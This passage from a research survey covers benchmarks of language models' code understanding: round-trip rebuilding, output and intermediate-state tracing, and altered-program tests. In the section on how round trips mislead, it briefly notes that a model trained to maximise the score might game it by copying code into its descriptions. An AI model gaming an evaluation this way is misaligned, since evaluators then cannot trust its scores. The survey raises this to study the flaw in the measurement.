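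Incorrect rebuilds can help find tests that catch faults. In *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026), Hamidi, Richter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe 40 faulty methods from real Python projects, then rebuild them from the descriptions. In one illustration, the description of a comment-formatting function mentioned punctuation but not which marks, and the rebuilt version checked for the wrong ones. The researchers then chose tests on which the rebuilt programs behaved differently from the originals. When only four tests were used, tests chosen this way caught about 4.3 times as many real faults as tests chosen using small mechanical edits to the code. With more than about 42 tests, using mechanical edits worked better.

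### Round-trip correctness

Allamanis and colleagues turned the procedure into a general score for models. Researchers had used simpler versions before, including a 2023 benchmark called HumanEvalExplain. Let M be the step from a program x to a description y, and M⁻¹ the step from a description to a rebuilt program x̂. The function sim(x̂, x) is 1 if the rebuilt program passes all of the original's tests and 0 if it doesn't. Round-trip correctness is the expected value of sim:

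RTC(x) = E over y from M(x) [ E over x̂ from M⁻¹(y) [ sim(x̂, x) ] ]

The outer average is over the descriptions the model might write, and the inner average is over the programs it might build from each description. In practice, the researchers sampled three descriptions and built one program from each. For one snippet, from a function that skips recently seen items, one description included the condition under which the code should run, another left it out, and the third was wrong. Only the description with the condition led to a working program, so the snippet scored 1/3.

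A model can sometimes rebuild code without any useful description, because a name such as `is_palindrome` gives the task away. To allow for this, the researchers repeated the rebuilding step with only the words "TODO: Implement." and subtracted that score from the round-trip score. They call the difference the lift. Three of the seven models they tested on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, scored as follows:

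| Model | Code from human descriptions | Round trip | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 75.6% | 40.2% | 30.4 points |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 63.4% | 34.8% | 19.6 points |
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5% | 8.3% | -0.2 points |

Round-trip scores are lower partly because the human descriptions include sample inputs and outputs. Across the seven models, the round-trip score correlated at 0.96 with the ordinary coding score. Allamanis and colleagues take this as evidence that the measure is valid. It is valid for comparing coding ability, but the high correlation is a reason for caution when judging explanations, since a model may score well mainly because it is good at writing code. The lift is more informative about explanations. By that measure, PaLM 2-S's descriptions helped it no more than the empty instruction did.

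The researchers also took 5,961 snippets from 58 open-source projects. Scores varied widely between projects, with the highest for a collection of textbook algorithms and the lowest for jedi, a library that analyses Python code. Before testing, the researchers discarded about 40% of the candidate snippets because deleting them did not affect the projects' tests, so any description of them would have passed, however wrong.

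Those models are old, but rebuilding whole files is still hard for newer ones. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash describe and rebuild 11 files from a Python mathematics library. On average, the rebuilt files passed 32% of the original tests. One file passed every test on every run, and four never passed any.

### Starting from the model's own program

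Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InverseCoder*, use a related measure that starts from a problem statement. The model writes a program, describes it, and writes a second program from its own description. In their notation, M writes code and M⁻¹ describes it, the reverse of the notation above. For a problem x, self-consistency is

1[ M(M⁻¹(M(x))) = M(x) ]

which is 1 if the two programs give the same outputs on the benchmark's inputs and 0 otherwise. The first program doesn't have to be correct. A model that misunderstands the problem but describes its wrong program accurately can still score 1, which is right for a test of explanations.

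Wu and colleagues trained models on descriptions that earlier versions of the same models wrote of existing code. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, self-consistency rose from 69.0% to 76.0% for a model based on CodeLlama and from 76.1% to 80.4% for one based on DeepSeek-Coder. They suggest that the training narrowed a gap between describing code and writing it. The models also became better at writing code in general, so we can't tell from self-consistency how much of the gain came from better descriptions.

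### Grading students' explanations

Teachers have adopted the same test because explain-in-plain-English questions take a long time to mark. In *Explaining Code with a Purpose* (Denny, Prather and colleagues, 2024), about 900 engineering students described eight short functions with uninformative names. A language model wrote code from each answer, and the system showed the student the code and its test results. Between 96% and 99.8% of students solved each task within the limit of 20 attempts, and most needed only one or two.

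The researchers sorted 1,600 of the answers by the level of understanding they showed. Answers that contained a misconception almost always produced failing code, while the great majority of those that stated the function's purpose produced working code. Line-by-line descriptions produced working code more often than not. For a function that counts even numbers, one successful answer was "find how many numbers divisible by 2". Another was a long paragraph that described each step of the loop, including how its counter increased.

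Smith, Fowler and colleagues (2025), in *ReDefining Code Comprehension*, tried to prevent such paragraphs by asking students only for a new function name of at most ten words. For the example function, `longest_positive_run_length` would be a good answer. On a final exam, 366 students each named one of four functions. The names averaged fewer than four words, and almost none described the code step by step.

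Short names created a different problem, because a vague name could still lead to correct code. One function counted the strings of a given length in a list. Some students called it `count_strings`, which leaves out the length condition, but GPT-4o still wrote the right code. The model was also given the function's input types, a list of strings and a whole number, and there are few other sensible uses for the number. The researchers then generated five programs from each name and required all five to pass. This stricter rule caught `count_strings` but not `count_same_length`, which is also too vague, and it rejected very few good names.

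### How a round trip can mislead

A description can pass this test by repeating the program word for word, since the rebuilder then only has to copy it back. Allamanis and colleagues think ordinary models are unlikely to do this, but warn that a model trained to maximise the score might. They limited descriptions to 128 characters, which also stopped wordier models from gaining an advantage. Arman and Molybog instead report the length of each description relative to its code. The file that Gemini rebuilt perfectly was only 48 lines long, and its description was 1.57 times as long as the code.

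A line-by-line paraphrase is harder to rule out, because it may be accurate enough to rebuild the program. The test measures how complete a description is. When Arman and Molybog used the score to search automatically for better instructions to the describing model, the best-scoring instructions required every import, the exact values of constants and the conditions for every error. These details help to rebuild a file, but they don't show that the model knows what the file is for. Limiting the description's length or asking for a name makes paraphrasing harder.

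The rebuilder can also repair a bad description, as GPT-4o did with `count_strings`. In another experiment by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 rebuilt working programs from 74% of the CodeLlama-based model's descriptions, and people did so from 87%. The people attempted only 30 problems and GPT-4 several hundred, so the gap may partly reflect which problems they got. The CodeLlama-based model scored 62% when it wrote code from the benchmark's own descriptions, and Wu and colleagues conclude that such models are better at describing code than at writing it. But GPT-4 and people are also better programmers than the model, and may have filled gaps in its descriptions.

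A weak rebuilder can make a good explanation look bad. Two open-weight models that Arman and Molybog tried scored zero on every file because they imported things that didn't exist. Even with Gemini, one faulty import in a central file could stop all of that file's tests from running. Hamidi and colleagues found that only 2% of the programs GPT-4o-mini rebuilt from detailed descriptions were indistinguishable from the originals. About a third of the rest crashed, perhaps often because the model knew nothing about the surrounding project. Khatib and colleagues decided against rebuilding programs for this reason. They wanted to know whether an explanation reflected a single changed symbol, and rebuilding errors could have hidden the answer, so they compared the explanations by hand.

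Finally, two errors can cancel out. Suppose the example function used `>=`, so that zeros counted towards a run. A model might call these "positive numbers" and then write `>=` again when given its own description. The round trip would succeed, though most readers would take the description to exclude zeros. Allamanis and colleagues deliberately used one model for both steps, because one model's descriptions might confuse another and lower the score of a model that codes well. That is reasonable for comparing coding ability, but it hides this kind of error. A different rebuilder would probably expose it, but might also repair other faults in the description. For testing explanations, it seems best to use at least two rebuilders, build several programs with each, and report how often they succeed with no description.

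### How round trips compare with other checks

The most direct recent comparison comes from claimcheck, which checks formal specifications instead of ordinary programs. A specification states what a program must guarantee, precisely enough for a computer to prove that the program meets it. If the specification doesn't match what the user asked for, the proof doesn't show that the program does what the user wanted. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

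In claimcheck, one model translates the specification into English without seeing the user's request. A second model compares this translation with the request. Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. About a third of the specifications were rewrites that kept the original meaning, so a judge couldn't do well just by spotting edits. Each score below is the average of the percentage of matching pairs accepted and the percentage of mismatched pairs rejected, so guessing would score 50. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge.

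| What the judge sees | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and specification | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, plus a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Request and blind translation, plus a similar list | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

When the translator could see the request, the share of mismatches the judge caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. But most of claimcheck's advantage came from fewer false alarms. In Lean, it rejected 88% of the mismatched pairs, while the judge with the list rejected 96%, so the direct check was better there if the main concern is missing a wrong specification.

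The advantage also depended on the judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91 and 95 with the direct check, and the two-step method beat the direct check with the list by at most a point. The researchers tested Gemini only on the version in which the judge also saw the specification. That version had been the weaker one for Sonnet, so the blind version might have helped Gemini more. They also cite Mathesis, an earlier comparison with DeepSeek-V3 in which the round trip lost clearly, by 0.65 to 0.85 on a combined measure of false alarms and misses. Round trips are not always better than asking a good judge directly. But these results may understate their value for ordinary code, because claimcheck ends with a model's opinion, whereas a rebuilt program can be run.

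Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it has the right information about a program. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) show why this can't replace checking the explanation. They trained small models to write an explanation of a program along with labels for properties such as its running time. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the correct labels from a model's internal activity while it processed the explanation. The classifier was right 98.6% of the time.

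The explanations were fluent but often described a different program. Given selection sort, which repeatedly moves the smallest remaining item into place, a model labelled the running time correctly but wrote that the code "computes the sum of a list with a single pass". In the examples the researchers reviewed, only about 18% of explanations gave the right running time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options. Ananthula and Kumarappan call such explanations unfaithful, but this report calls them inaccurate because they describe the program incorrectly.

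This is weak evidence about current models. The ones tested were no larger than GPT-2 (2019), and the researchers had deliberately trained them on explanations that didn't match the code. Still, increasing the weight of the classifier's objective in training by up to 10,000 times did not improve the explanations, because that objective affected the model's internal activity and not the words it wrote. A round trip would have caught the selection-sort mistake, because one program would have sorted the list and the other would have added it up.

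## Tracing what a program does

Tracing questions avoid most of the problems of grading explanations. The tester runs the program and compares what happens with the model's answer, so no second model has to rebuild the program or judge the wording.

### Predicting outputs and inputs

Many recent tracing tests build on a benchmark from January 2024. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, collected 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines and set two tasks for each. In output prediction, the model sees the function and an input and gives the value that the function returns. In input prediction, it sees the function and an output and gives any input that produces it. For the example function, the two tasks would look like this:

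```python
assert f([3, 1, -2, 4, 5, 6, 0, 7]) == ??   # output prediction
assert f(??) == 3                           # input prediction
```

The tester replaces the question marks with the model's answer and runs the line. The first question has only one correct answer, 3, while the second has infinitely many, including the list 1, 1, 1. Gu and colleagues expected input prediction to require a better grasp of what the function is for, but it can also be easier to pass without that understanding. Someone who wrongly thought the function counted positive numbers could also answer 1, 1, 1 and be marked correct.

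Code Llama 34B, a code model, wrote about 102,000 candidate functions. The researchers removed any that were long, slow or heavy on arithmetic, so that a good programmer could answer each question in a minute or so without taking notes. When GPT-4 had to answer at once, it got 63% of the outputs and 67% of the inputs right. Reasoning step by step first raised those scores to 82% and 75%. Some of its remaining mistakes were on very simple code. For example, one function returned "Half Life" for any number between 0 and 1000 and "Not found" for larger numbers, but GPT-4 consistently answered "Half Life" for 6173.

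The results also showed that a model can get better at writing code without getting better at tracing it. WizardCoder 34B is a version of Code Llama 34B with extra training on material from GPT models. That training raised its score for writing short programs from 53.7% to 73.2%, but WizardCoder traced programs no better than Code Llama did.

By August 2025, CRUXEval could no longer rank the leading models. *STEPWISE-CODEX-Bench* (Yan, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 98.0% for o4-mini and 97.6% for DeepSeek-R1. The first two differ by about two functions out of 800. The questions had also been public for a year and a half, so the models may have scored higher because they had seen them in training. Testers can check for this by changing the inputs or the code.

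### How a right output can hide a wrong trace

Even without contamination, a correct output doesn't show that the model followed the program. Suppose that someone tracing the eight-number list misreads the example function and thinks it updates `best` only when a run ends:

| Number read | 3 | 1 | -2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `best`, correct trace | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
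| `best`, misreading | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Both traces end at 3, so output prediction on this list doesn't distinguish them. The tester could try the list 1, 2, 3, which ends while the run is still going. The function returns 3, but the misreading predicts 0. Or the tester could keep the original list and ask for the value of `best` just after the program reads the 6. This second test is an intermediate-state question, which asks about a variable or branch at a given moment.

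### Equivalent programs and intermediate states

*CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the mathematics study with nearly the same name, is the most detailed test of this kind. It checks whether a model predicts the same outputs for different programs that do the same thing, and whether it can also identify what happens while those programs run.

Gao and colleagues had seven models solve problems from HumanEval and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. They kept solutions that passed all the tests, had enough branches and loops to be nontrivial, and weren't too similar to each other. This left 255 implementations of 60 problems, with about eight test inputs per problem on average.

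For the intermediate-state questions, the researchers recorded the value of every variable while the programs ran. Five models then picked error-prone moments from these records and wrote questions about them. One sample they worked from uses a function that adds up the numbers in a grid but skips the rest of a row when it reaches -1. The task is to give the total just after the function leaves the row 10, -1, 5. The total was 6 before that row, and the function adds the 10 before it reaches -1, so the answer is 16. Experts spent about 110 hours checking the implementations and questions, and kept 243 of the questions.

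For a problem P, let M(c, x) be the output that the model predicts for implementation c on input x, and let y be the true output. Strict output consistency is

I(P) = 1 if M(c, x) = y for every implementation c and every test (x, y); otherwise 0

The process score is the share of intermediate-state questions that the model answers correctly:

W(P) = correct answers about P's intermediate states / number of such questions

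The overall score is their product:

RCS(P) = I(P) × W(P)

A model that predicts every output and answers three of four intermediate-state questions scores 0.75. If it gets one output wrong on one implementation, it scores 0. The table gives the averages, in percent, for a plain prompt and for one that told the model to execute the program step by step before answering:

| Model | Plain: outputs (I) | Plain: states (W) | Plain: product | Step by step: outputs (I) | Step by step: states (W) | Step by step: product |
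|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85 | 19 | 16 | 88 | 65 | 56 |
| o3 | 84 | 10 | 9 | 82 | 68 | 54 |
| Claude 4.5 | 66 | 62 | 39 | 68 | 64 | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 | 12 | 62 | 7 | 56 | 63 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56 | 68 | 40 | 65 | 65 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33 | 63 | 21 | 34 | 63 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 42 | 28 | 12 | 52 | 65 | 33 |
| Qwen-3 | 5 | 9 | 0.3 | 12 | 19 | 3 |

GPT-5 with the plain prompt is the clearest case of right outputs with wrong intermediate states. It correctly predicted every output of every implementation for 85% of the problems, but did not answer all the intermediate-state questions correctly for any problem. Gao and colleagues call this "superficial execution" and conclude that models often use shortcuts to reach correct outputs.

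The rest of the table is less supportive. Half of the models answered more than 60% of the intermediate-state questions with either prompt, and Claude 3.7 showed the opposite pattern, with many correct states but few fully consistent outputs. GPT-5's process score also more than tripled when the prompt asked for step-by-step execution. A change of prompt is unlikely to have given it a new understanding of programs. Without that instruction, it may have skipped the intermediate steps or answered in a form that the grader rejected. Some questions only ask whether a condition is true or false, so o3's score of 10% on questions involving logic looks too low for poor tracing alone to explain.

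With the step-by-step prompt, seven of the eight models scored between 63% and 68% on intermediate states. Such similar scores are odd for models of such different strength, and some of the questions they missed may be ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. The exact figures also deserve some caution because the strict percentages are all multiples of 1/91, which doesn't fit a benchmark of 60 problems.

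The researchers also had models review and revise their answers. This method produced the best overall score, 59% for o3 after two rounds, but a second round sometimes made results worse. When the method wrongly flagged a correct output as an error, models rewrote intermediate steps that had been right.

**Consistency across implementations.** GPT-5 averaged 95% accuracy across individual implementations but was fully consistent on only 85% of problems. This gap isn't evidence that the model is sensitive to coding style, although Gao and colleagues attribute such gaps to style differences. A model that erred at random on 5% of implementations would get all four or five versions of a problem right only about 80% of the time.

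Better evidence comes from comparing code by its author. Each family of models did best on code that the same family had written:

| Models tested | Accuracy on own family's code | Best result on another family's code | Average on other families' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 98.2% | 97.4% | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek | 91.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini | 93.4% | 92.0% | 89.7% |
| Claude | 94.1% | 91.2% | 88.9% |
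| Qwen | 76.3% | 76.2% | 71.7% |

All five families would be unlikely to show this pattern by chance, but the advantage over the next-best family is at most about three points. Part of that advantage may come from the choice of problems, since OpenAI's models contributed 74 implementations and Qwen's only 21. If a family's surviving solutions were mostly for problems that its models found easy, those solutions would also be easier for those models to trace.

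### Long runs and newer models

The most recent results come from *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026), which uses 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to contest problems. Each case has four questions. Two ask for the program's output, first on an input that leads to a short run and then on one that leads to a long run. The other two ask for the values of several variables during the long run, once in the middle of a loop and once just after it. The models could not run code.

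In one case, the program reads a string of 0s and 1s and counts the stretches that reduce to 1 under a repeated logical operation. The same loop runs once per character, so it repeats 5 times for the short input and 1,002 times for the long one.

| Model | Reasoning | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
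| GPT-5.6 Sol | minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In 2,397 pairs of Python questions that used the same code with a shorter and a longer input, 528 pairs had a correct answer only for the shorter input and 147 only for the longer one. Unfamiliar or confusing code can't explain the drop in accuracy, because the code in each pair is identical. Length may not be the only cause, because the longer inputs also changed the arithmetic, the branches taken and the size of the answers.

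The last column is more interesting for intermediate states. In the contest program above, the output is one of the variables after the loop, yet on long runs GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the output correctly more often than the full set of variables. CoRE looked for this same pattern, which appears here in a newer model with reasoning switched on. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a prediction of the full set counted as correct only if every variable was right.

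One group of cases was almost impossible for all the models. It used a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, with 30 different inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol got 6 of 120 questions right, and the other models and settings got none.

### Whether separate questions show how a model got its answer

If a model gives the right output but the wrong intermediate state, it didn't necessarily guess the output. In these tests the model answers the two kinds of question separately, so it has to work out the state afresh. It might trace the program correctly to get the output, then slip when asked about the state. It might also guess the output, then trace carefully when asked about a variable.

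A model can also reach the output by a sound method without working out the intermediate state. A person who knows what the example function is for can find the answer by looking at the list, without thinking about `cur`. In the contest case, the long input is the pair 01 repeated 501 times, and the output is 251,502. Working through one to four repeats by hand gives 2, 6, 12 and 20, which fits the rule n × (n + 1), and 501 × 502 is 251,502. Someone who found that rule would understand the program better than someone who traced all 1,002 steps, but might still get the value of a variable at step 502 wrong.

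*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* lists the same possibilities and concludes that accuracy alone can't distinguish between them. Intermediate-state questions help show how much a model can work out about a program, but they provide little evidence about whether its account of an earlier answer is faithful.

### Real projects

Contest solutions and generated functions are tidier than most software. For *CodeSense*, Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran 744 open-source projects in Python, C and Java on test inputs and recorded what happened. They used the recordings to write 4,495 questions, a count they later revised to 4,483. Some questions are about a single statement or a short block, and others are about how often a loop repeats, whether the program takes a branch, or whether two pointers in C refer to the same place in memory.

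The 14 models were mostly small or from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. None got more than half of the single-statement blocks right in Python, or as many as 30% in C. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best overall, got about 20% of three-statement Python blocks right. Predicting inputs was even harder, with accuracy around 12% for small functions. Models did better when they only had to give a range for a value, but only if the prompt included worked examples.

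Three models scored much lower on these questions than on CRUXEval's. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B fell from 75% to 37%, Qwen2.5-14B from 52% to 27%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 50% to 30%. But some of the difficulty may have little to do with understanding code. Library calls were among the hardest statements, and some of the libraries report the time or details of the computer. Nobody could predict a statement's result from the code if it depends on the machine that ran it.

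In a newer test on real projects, *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked models which functions call which others when a program runs. They did not ask about values. These calls make up the program's call graph, which programmers use to judge what a change might affect. In the Block Model, this question concerns relations between blocks during execution.

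The researchers took source files from more than 1,600 projects in Python, JavaScript and Java. They had a model add code so that each file could run by itself, then recorded the calls made when it ran. They tested ten models on 2,129 of these programs and scored them by F1, which penalises both missed and invented calls. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 72.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 second with 64.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 62.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 60.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 31.8% because it left out most of the calls.

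Li and colleagues then looked at calls that Claude Opus 4.6 had invented, and found three common causes:

- **Branches that never ran.** In one program, a function had two branches, and the input always led to the first. The model also listed a call from the second.
- **The wrong version of a function.** Several types of object can each have their own version of a function such as `close`. The model named the general type written in the code, where the program used a more specific one.
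- **Naming conventions.** When a program created an object, the model listed the object's class as if it were a function. The recording tool didn't count this as a call.

The first two are failures to follow the program's execution, while the third is only a difference in how the answer is written. Such differences seem to account for much of the smaller models' low scores. After training on 8,454 similar programs, a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 9.5% to 65.1%, higher than GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no such training. Given its size, the model more likely learned what a correct answer looks like than overtook those two at understanding programs.

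### Steering a program and counting its steps

The DexBench benchmark, from *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026), pairs two tasks that are meant to be harder to answer by recognising a familiar program. The model first predicts which lines of a program will run for a given input. It then has to change the input so that the program reaches a branch it had missed. When the example function is given the list 1, 2, 3, every line runs except the `cur = 0` under `else`. Changing the 2 to -2 makes that line run too.

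DexBench has 445 such pairs, drawn from CRUXEval, HumanEval and PythonSaga, a set of more complex Python programs. A model gets credit for a pair only if it completes both tasks. Of the 13 models tested, Claude Sonnet 4 did best. The table shows its results on the first try, with a last column that multiplies the two separate scores:

| Source of programs | Lines that run | Changed input | Both | Expected if unrelated |
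|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval | 91.9% | 94.3% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| HumanEval | 83.0% | 84.0% | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| PythonSaga | 59.6% | 91.5% | 55.3% | 54.5% |

On PythonSaga, Grok-4 completed both tasks for 51.1% of the programs, GPT-5 Mini for 29.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 4.3%. Hasanov and colleagues argue that this combined score measures understanding better than either task alone, because it shows whether a model grasps why a program takes one path rather than another.

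The last column casts some doubt on this. If both tasks depended on one understanding of each program, a model that succeeded at one should be more likely to succeed at the other. On the HumanEval programs, the combined score could have been as high as 83%, but it was almost exactly what it would be if the two results were independent. The combined scores for GPT-5 Mini and Grok-4 were also within two points of what they would be if the results were independent. Models seem to fail the two tasks for separate reasons. Some failures come from a missing answer or a misread instruction. Others come from errors about the code, as when Claude Sonnet 4 confused two similar Python functions for splitting text, `split()` and `splitlines()`.

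Yan and colleagues, who reported the near-perfect CRUXEval scores, built a replacement called SX-Bench. They combined simple functions into programs with about nine parts and asked models how many basic operations, such as additions and comparisons, each program would carry out. Knowing what a program is for doesn't help much with counting its operations. For the example function and the eight-number list, the count is 20: eight comparisons with 0, six comparisons of `cur` with `best`, and six additions.

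On the harder questions, which average about 70 operations, o3 scored 78.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.3% and DeepSeek-R1 54.6%. GPT-4.1, the best model without built-in reasoning, scored 14.7%. Each question included about nine inputs and a model had to get all of them right, so these scores are lower than the models' accuracy on individual inputs. A model that was right 97% of the time on each input would score about 76%.

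### Whether failure only shows limited working memory

One objection to all these tests is that a model might understand a program and still lose track while tracing it, as people do. No programmer would trace 1,002 passes through a loop by hand. They would run the program or use a debugger, which pauses a program and shows its variables. Even on short functions, the undergraduates in the obfuscation experiment correctly predicted only 40% of the original programs' outputs.

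Experts make such mistakes too. The CodeSense paper opens with a C function that runs some dangerous code if `3465>=n>=2287`, and says that an input making `n` equal to 2,760 would trigger it. In C it would not, because the computer first evaluates `3465>=n`, which gives 1 or 0, and then checks whether that result is at least 2,287. The researchers obviously understood what the function was meant to do, and their later slides have a corrected version.

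The objection is strongest for long runs, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. A model that carried out each step correctly 99.9% of the time would complete 70 steps without a mistake 93% of the time, but 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. Its knowledge of the programming language would be the same in both cases. A low score on long runs is therefore weak evidence of misunderstanding if the same model does well on short ones, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

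Limited memory is a poor explanation for failures on short programs. Gu and colleagues designed CRUXEval so that memory would not be the obstacle, and recognizing that 6173 is more than 1000 requires little memory. Memory also doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 listed a call from a branch that the program never took.

The October 2026 study also tested the idea more directly, by checking whether how long each Python program ran and how much data it held at its peak predicted errors among questions of the same type. Each doubling of run length was associated with about 5% higher odds of an error, and each doubling of peak data with about 2% higher odds, but neither effect was clearly different from zero. This doesn't rule out a memory limit, because comparing only questions of the same type leaves out the large gap between the short and long runs. But it suggests that the models' errors depend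 on more than the amount they have to keep track of.

### Reasoning at length and running the code

Letting a model reason before it answers affects its score more than almost anything else in these tests. Across all four question types in the October 2026 benchmark, high reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 25% to 75%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 9% to 64% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 6% to 39%. On the harder SX-Bench questions, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score from 5% to 35%.

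Reasoning step by step doesn't always help. In CodeSense, asking models to do so made little difference on single statements, though it helped some models with loops. In DexBench, the reasoning model QwQ-32B did worse than its ordinary counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B, on the CRUXEval programs (11% against 18% for both tasks) but better on the HumanEval ones (13% against 8%).

With reasoning, a model can write down the value of each variable and look back at it, as the more successful students did in the 2004 study. A high score then shows that the model knows the rules of the language and can apply them step by step, whereas a high score without reasoning would show that it can tell what a program does more or less at a glance. Testing with reasoning is closer to what teachers mean by tracing, and it is probably fairer, since models normally work this way. But scores from the two settings aren't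 comparable, so a report that a model "can't trace code" is of little use unless it includes which setting the testers used.

Letting the model run the code changes the test much more. A model with a Python interpreter can answer any output question by running the program, and can find intermediate states by printing them. It can also solve input-prediction and DexBench questions by trying inputs until one works. Gu and colleagues accept this, but argue that a good code model should be able to follow a program without running it, as a strong programmer can.

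It is less clear whether the ability to trace programs matters in practice. Meta trained a small version of its Code World Model on records of Python programs running. According to *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, this raised its score for predicting outputs on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. But its score barely changed on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real bugs and can run code as they work, going from 18.6% to 18.4%.

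## Asking about altered versions of the same program

A model that gives the right output for one program and one input may have traced the program, used a shortcut or remembered the answer. Testers can often tell these apart by changing something and asking again. They can change the input, rewrite the code in a way that leaves its behaviour alone, or make a small edit that changes the behaviour. The example function returns 3 for the list 3, 1, -2, 4, 5, 6, 0, 7. Each kind of change has its own correct answer, and its own wrong answer to look out for:

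| Change | In the example | Correct answer | Revealing wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | The 5 in the list becomes -5 | 2 | 3, the answer to the original question |
| Behaviour-preserving change | The function's name becomes `count_positives` | 3 | 6, the number of positive numbers |
| Behaviour-altering change | `x > 0` becomes `x >= 0` | 5 | 3, the original program's answer |

New inputs show whether the model can handle the program in general or only one question about it. A behaviour-preserving change shows how much the model depends on names and layout. A behaviour-altering change shows whether the model's answers are based on the actual code or on what similar code usually does. A model that misses details may do well on behaviour-preserving changes and badly on behaviour-altering ones, so testers need both.

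### New inputs

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, altered the inputs of CRUXEval, the set of short Python functions from the previous section. A program changed each input at random but preserved its type, so a list of numbers stayed a list of numbers. The researchers ran the functions to get the correct outputs, and kept the 684 functions that had ten different new inputs.

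Besides average accuracy, they measured how often a model got every new input to a function right. They call this program-level strict robustness, or PSR:

PSR = (1/|P|) × Σ over p in P [ Π over i from 1 to n of 1( f(p, xᵢ) = yᵢ ) ]

Here P is the set of programs, f(p, xᵢ) is the model's prediction for program p on its i-th new input, and yᵢ is the true output. The inner term is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so a single mistake makes the product 0 for that program.

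The table shows five of the 14 models. The last column gives the strict score each model would get if its mistakes were spread randomly across programs and inputs.

| Model | Original input | New inputs | All ten right | Expected from random mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 83% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56% | 10% |
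| Nemotron 14B | 67.3% | 65.1% | 33% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B (instruct) | 47.2% | 47.8% | 21% | 0.1% |

GPT-5.2 matched Gemini 3 Pro on the original inputs but lost almost 20 points on the new ones, while the other models in the table barely changed. It even did much worse than GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and older model from the same company.

Spiess and colleagues argue that a model that understands a program should get all of its outputs right, so GPT-5.2's 56% is more informative than its 99%. But if GPT-5.2 had made mistakes at random with the same average accuracy, it would have scored only about 10% instead of 56%, so its mistakes were concentrated in certain programs. On programs where it made any mistake, it got an average of 4.6 of the ten inputs wrong. It seems to follow some programs well and others poorly, rather than being unreliable on all of them.

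The strict score can also distinguish models with similar average scores. Nemotron 7B got 43% of the new inputs right and the instruct version of Qwen2.5 7B got 42%, but Nemotron got all ten right for 4% of the programs, compared with 17% for Qwen. Nemotron is a reasoning model, and its mistakes may be spread across more programs because each long chain of reasoning is another chance to make one.

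New inputs can also make a program follow a longer path. Across all 14 models, accuracy was 59% on runs with at most one decision, such as a branch or a check on whether to repeat a loop, and 34% on runs with more than 27. The longer runs also came from different programs, so the number of decisions may not be the only cause. Gemini 3 Pro didn't follow the trend.

### Inputs that make the program fail

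Some of the altered inputs caused an exception, an error that stops a Python program unless the code handles it. The example function would raise one if the list contained a word, because Python can't check whether a word is greater than 0. Spiess and colleagues put the more than 800 inputs that caused exceptions in a separate test, because programmers often need to predict such failures when they look for bugs.

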